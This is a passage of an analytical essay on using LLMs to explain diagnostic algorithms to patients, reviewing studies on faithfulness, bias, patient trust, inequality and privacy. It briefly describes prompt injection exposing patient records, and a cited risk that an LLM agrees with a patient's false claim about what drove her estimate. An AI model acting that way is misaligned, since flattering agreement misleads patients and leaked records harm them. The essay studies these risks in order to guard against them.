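The errors were more common for women and younger employees. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. Because GPT-4o mini misdescribed that range, it gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. It did so for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the stated age of the younger employees, the accuracy of their explanations barely changed. The LLM made more mistakes for younger employees because more of them had experience in that range, not because of their age.

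Hiding people's sex, age and other protected attributes from the LLM did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o mini described women's data correctly 95.6% of the time when it received these attributes and 84.2% when it did not, because without the attributes it more often replaced the women's real data with values typical of successful employees. Using a better model did solve the problem, since none of the 19 significant group differences in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

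The better models also showed differences in what their explanations covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences of this kind. It assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the features beyond the main three when the LLM was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

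GPT-4.1 also used a less positive mix of words for boys than for girls in the student data, and relabelling the girls as boys removed the gap. GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health almost only when it was poor. Nearly half the time it also claimed that health affected the outcome, although its instructions stated that the predictive model had not used health.

Only the two most accurate LLMs produced no significant differences between groups, and only when protected attributes were withheld, though the samples were too small to rule out modest differences. A hospital could rarely withhold those attributes, because diagnostic algorithms often use age and sex, and an explanation that left out an important factor would be incomplete. The predictive models in the study never used protected attributes, so the study doesn't show how well LLMs would explain a diagnosis in which age or sex affected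 the result.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Munch and Bjerring suggest training the LLM on diverse and accurate examples, checking its explanations against medical literature, and adding rules that keep it within set limits. Better examples should help, especially if many contain features that work against medical expectations. The experts would have to describe these features as the algorithm treated them, without changing the descriptions to fit those expectations.

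Checking the literature is useful for medical background, such as what the density of a tumour means. It might also catch the false claim about genes and lifestyle, if research has settled what usually causes the disease. But it can't show why an algorithm gave its output, and it could make an explanation less faithful. Suppose an algorithm has learned to rate a lump as less likely to be malignant when the patient has a family history of cancer, because people with such a history have more scans and so more of their harmless lumps end up in the data. The patient would learn from a faithful explanation that her family history lowered the estimate. A check against PubMed, the database of medical research that Munch and Bjerring mention, would flag this as an error. If the LLM changed the explanation to match the research, it would seem sensible to the patient, but she would lose her chance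 to question a doubtful rule.

Rules are more promising if they tie the text to the SHAP values. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, took this approach with predictions of death among heart-failure patients in intensive care. Ordinary code lists which factors raised or lowered the estimate, and an LLM combines this list with medical knowledge and the patient's notes. This resembles TalkToModel's templates but leaves the LLM more freedom. The researchers scored medical plausibility separately from coverage of the SHAP values. Their explanations covered factors that made up 94% of the main SHAP contributions. An LLM judge rated the explanations far above a plain list of SHAP values for helping readers make sense of the case (0.79 against 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but about the same for faithfulness (0.76 against 0.75).

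A hospital can also compare each finished text with its SHAP table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automated this in three steps:

1. An LLM extracts what the text says about each feature's value, direction and rank.
2. A simple program compares these claims with the table and lists any mismatches.
3. An LLM rewrites the text, and the check runs again.

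They started with 100 explanations, of which about 30 contained errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number with errors fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Among the 40 explanations about diabetes or stroke, the number with errors fell from 12 to 1. The method needs only a few more calls to an LLM, so it should cost far less than human review.

Trying to improve the style as well undid most of the gain. When another LLM suggested ways to make the text more coherent, 25 to 28 explanations still had errors after two revisions, and the order of importance became less accurate than at the start. Some suggestions grouped similar factors together regardless of rank, or reversed a feature's direction to fit common sense. A hospital that wants readable explanations should therefore run the comparison after all the editing.

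The check itself can fail. Some of the remaining errors were false alarms, in which the LLM misread a correct text. Missed errors would be more dangerous, but He and Martens did not search for them. They adapted their method from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) and rely on its earlier test, which found no missed errors. The explanations were also short, and each covered four features. Patients would ask follow-up questions, and the answers may contain claims that no SHAP table covers. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (Cano Cordoba, 2026) lists conflict avoidance among the risks of LLM explainers. For example, if a patient insists that her smoking must have raised the estimate, an LLM might agree even if the algorithm has no data on smoking.

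Comparing the text with the table also doesn't correct errors in the SHAP values. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, address this by testing claims on the model itself. If a draft explanation says that a feature drove the decision, their system changes that feature, runs the model again and drops the claim if the decision stays the same. They tested this on models that play a computer game, and measured how often predictions based on the explanation were correct. Their system scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best earlier method. Asking the LLM to reflect on its own draft, without running the model, scored 0.18.

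A score of 0.46 is still low, but these models are harder to explain than a typical tumour classifier. On three datasets like those TalkToModel used, the method was only competitive with earlier ones. Kim and colleagues warn that such familiar datasets are a weak test, because an LLM can often predict a model's output from general knowledge of the subject. The method is attractive for a hospital because it could answer the patient who wanted to know what the estimate would have been without the density reading.

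### When the diagnostic system is itself an LLM

A hospital might use an LLM both to make a diagnosis and to explain it. Such a system normally comes with no SHAP table, so the explanation is text the model generates about how it reached the diagnosis, and there is nothing to check it against line by line.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such accounts help to predict what a model will do. They gave 18 LLMs short descriptions of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical: heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Each LLM gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two facts, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

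$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or about 33%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model, so for the models with the largest gains, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain was largest on the diabetes dataset, averaging 43%. A model's own explanation also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than an explanation from a different LLM that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, though the advantage is small.

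In 5–15% of cases, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. The rate was 6–9% for the larger commercial models that Mayne and colleagues list. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. In the breast cancer cases, explanations were most often misleading when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

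These results support using an LLM's explanation as evidence about how it reached a diagnosis, but not as a reliable record. They are averages over simplified cases, and the readers were other LLMs, not patients. Part of the unpredictability also comes from models sometimes giving different answers to the same question.

A hospital could test an individual explanation the way Kim and colleagues test theirs. If the LLM attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, the hospital can change the age in her record and ask again, several times if the answers vary. This is easy when the record is a short list of facts. In a long set of clinical notes, the same fact may appear in many places and affect how doctors described everything else, so changing one thing at a time would be much harder.

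## Would patients be well informed, equally served and protected?

Even an accurate explanation can mislead a patient if it makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Participants judged each image with and without help from an AI system, which was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Some saw only the system's diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can analyse images. The table shows how each kind of help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

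| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same gain and loss for LLM explanations from the published version, as well as the 14.6-point loss for the verdict alone.

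On average, LLM explanations helped most, though the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. They did well because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, LLM explanations would help more than the bare verdict whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But explanations are also supposed to help patients contest mistakes, and when the AI was wrong, LLM explanations made people even less likely to notice than the bare verdict did. That difference was statistically significant.

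The explanations often relied on ambiguous signs but seldom mentioned signs that were absent from the image, so fabrication was not the main cause. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM pointed out that its two halves did not match. Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, but a lay person may not know that. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is a reason to worry about answers like Munch and Bjerring's sample, which mentions "key considerations" without specifying which conclusion they supported.

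Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, whose accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. However, the doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. The bare verdict raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the LLM explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students did the same task and deferred to the AI more. Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with an LLM explanation.

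The experiment does not show how patients would respond to their own results. Participants had only a photograph of a stranger's skin, while a patient knows her own history and can ask her doctor questions. She may therefore notice if the algorithm used a false fact about her. But if the facts are right and the algorithm has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, she is in much the same position as the participants. So explanations will probably help patients contest false inputs more than faulty inferences.

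GPT-4V also gave reasons for the AI's verdict, whereas an explanation based on SHAP values should include the factors against it. Including those factors might make patients less deferential, but someone would have to test this. A plain warning might also help. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu argues that a good health AI should sometimes tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer."

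### Simplified reports in Munich

A trial with real patients was more encouraging. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), by Philipp Prucker and colleagues, enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having routine CT scans. The researchers assigned them alternately to two groups. One group read the standard report, and the other read a version that Llama 3.3 70B had put into plainer language. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two. Hellmich (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, reports how many patients in each group rated their report favourably:

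| Rating | Standard report | Simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 17% | 81% |
| Easy to understand | 9% | 80% |
| Helpful | 29% | 82% |
| Informative | 27% | 82% |

These differences are large, but the patients rated their own comprehension and were not tested on it. They also knew which kind of report they had. One of Hellmich's examples shows why ratings may not be enough. The radiologist had noted a small amount of fluid around the heart, and the LLM added, "This is a common finding". The quoted part of the original contains no such reassurance. The reassurance may be correct, but a patient could rate it as helpful even if it were wrong.

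Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They classed most of the factual errors as severe (4% of all reports). They checked every report and corrected the mistakes before patients saw them, so the trial does not support the selective human review that Munch and Bjerring propose.

Simplifying a radiology report is also easier than explaining an algorithm, because the radiologist has already decided which findings matter and described them in words. An LLM explaining a diagnostic algorithm has to start from a table of numbers. The trial is good evidence that LLMs can write text patients find clear. To learn whether patients understand an algorithm's output, a hospital could ask them afterwards which factors raised the estimate. It could also give volunteers an invented case containing a false fact and count how many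 object.

### Unequal explanations

Average results can hide large differences between patients. Munch and Bjerring argue that people of higher socioeconomic status are, on average, better at putting their needs into words, which patients have to do in the system. If so, the LLM would give its best explanations to people who already tend to get better healthcare. This would be indirect discrimination, because the system would apply the same rules to everyone but put people of lower socioeconomic status at a disadvantage.

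Munch and Bjerring support the difference with a study of language development in the first year of life, which is weak evidence of how adults would question an LLM. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) provide more relevant evidence in *The AI Gap*. They surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and collected 6,482 prompts that participants had written to chatbots. People near the bottom used chatbots less often, so they probably had less practice. Their prompts averaged 27.0 words, compared with 18.4 for people near the top, and used slightly more concrete language. But a longer, more concrete question might well get a better answer. The study shows that people of different classes write differently to LLMs, but not who gets better explanations.

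People often struggle to tell an LLM what it needs to know. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full descriptions, three LLMs from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly used search engines or their own knowledge.

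Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Missing information was only part of the problem. Across all the conversations, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66–73% of cases, so many people received a correct suggestion and did not use it.

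This supports the general worry about relying on patients' messages, but an LLM that explains a diagnosis should need less information from them, because it would already have the details of the case. The patient would only have to say what puzzles her. The discrimination argument also depends on a difference between social groups, but the experiment's main results are averages for the public as a whole.

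A hospital could make patients less dependent on asking good questions by having the LLM start the conversation. The LLM could give every patient a short explanation of the main factors, then offer common questions to choose from and ask whether anything is unclear. Even a patient who typed nothing would learn the essentials. The hospital should test this on real people with different levels of education, not on patients simulated by LLMs. When Bean and colleagues tried such simulations, the LLMs did better than real people and poorly predicted which problems people would find difficult.

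Some inequalities would remain even if patients asked better questions. The study of explanations for loan applicants, students and employees found that errors were uneven across social groups, even though no one had to type a question.

Munch and Bjerring concede that doctors have class biases too, but think doctors may be better placed to correct for these biases, because a doctor can notice from a patient's gaze that she is confused or anxious and offer more help, which a text-only LLM cannot do. The comparison is fair if the alternative to the LLM is a conversation with a specialist, but less so if the hospital can't afford a specialist. A patient who struggles to type may still prefer an imperfect explanation to none.

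### Voice and video

Munch and Bjerring expected that models able to process images and sound might eventually solve this problem. Part of the solution existed by August 2026. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a video version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, with 15 actors who played patients in 100 scenarios. The actors gave it 90% for making them feel fully understood and 88% for ease and convenience, compared with 81% and 71% for the text version. They also preferred its explanations of their conditions to those of primary care doctors on video calls.

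Speech therefore seems to remove much of the difficulty of typing. Noticing unspoken confusion is harder. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored only 29% on recognising emotional state and expression. It also sometimes detected a problem but failed to act on it. The doctors in the main experiment had their cameras off, so their faces were not visible, and no real patients took part.

Hesitation is hard for other systems to recognise as well. *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 300 people answering questions, some meant to provoke mixed feelings. One model, AffectGPT, scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a transcript and 0.64 with one. Training it on the task raised the score to 0.72. The words may carry most of the information, or the model may make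 poor use of faces and voices. The LLMs in the study were small, so the best current ones may do better.

Non-verbal cues are also ambiguous, as *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) points out in a survey of LLMs in mental health. A patient who looks away may be confused, frightened or just tired. Doctors face the same ambiguity, and Munch and Bjerring don't say how often doctors read such cues correctly. For now, an LLM would probably do better to ask the patient whether she has understood than to guess from her face. Asking also avoids recording her face, which would add to the sensitive data the hospital has to protect.

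### Privacy

An LLM can reveal private information from its training data. In the proposed system, the hospital would fine-tune the LLM on diagnostic cases. If these came from real patients, parts of their records might appear in an answer to somebody else. Munch and Bjerring also warn of prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that manipulates the LLM into giving a response it should not. Such an input could expose any records the LLM can access while answering.

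Munch and Bjerring consider these risks more serious than the risk of a doctor leaking information, because hospitals can limit who has access and doctors have strict professional duties of confidentiality. The point about duties is a good one, since a doctor may recognise a suspicious request and has a career to lose. But a hospital can also limit what an LLM receives, perhaps more strictly than it can limit what a doctor knows. If the software supplies only the record of the patient who has logged in, a hostile message cannot extract another patient's record. Scale is the stronger reason for concern, because a fault in shared software could expose thousands of patients rather than the few an indiscreet doctor usually exposes.

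Munch and Bjerring suggest three remedies without estimating what they would cost. The most technical is differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on any one person's data. Formally, training is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one patient's data. Here $M(D)$ is the model that training on $D$ produces, $S$ is any set of possible models, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Ignoring $\delta$, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including a patient's data can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which guarantees very little.

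Developers usually achieve this by limiting the effect of each training example and adding random noise. That takes more computation and tends to make the model less accurate, especially when there are few examples. A model trained on a hospital's 5,000 expert answers could lose a lot of accuracy, particularly in unusual cases. The experts might also write several answers about one patient, so the protection would have to cover all of them together.

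Avoiding training on real records may be cheaper. The experts could write their answers about invented cases, or the hospital could use an existing LLM without fine-tuning it. Invented cases would have to be realistic and varied, and an LLM without fine-tuning might explain less well. Neither of these approaches nor differential privacy protects the record that the LLM receives when a patient asks a question.

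Restricting access helps with that, but it requires secure logins, separate permissions and staff to maintain them. It doesn't necessarily make explanations less accurate, but it could exclude patients who struggle to log in or rely on relatives for help. The system should also work on a phone, because Bassignana and colleagues found that daily access to smartphones was similar across social classes, while people of lower status had less access to laptops and tablets.

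Monitoring requires software to flag suspicious conversations and people to investigate them. If the software blocks too much, patients will lose legitimate answers. The logs are another collection of sensitive data, and some patients may ask fewer questions if they know the hospital keeps them. A hospital can limit these risks by restricting who reads the logs and deleting them early, but it would then have less evidence when investigating a leak.

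The Munich hospital took a further precaution by running the LLM on its own computers, so it did not have to send patients' reports to an outside company. This does not stop the LLM from revealing information to the wrong user, and the hospital has to secure the computers itself. Running the LLM this way also adds fixed costs. In the earlier example, where the hospital broke even after 10,000 explanations, an extra 100,000 euros for equipment and maintenance would raise that number to about 13,500. The hospital may also have to use a smaller model than it could rent, which would probably make the explanations less faithful.
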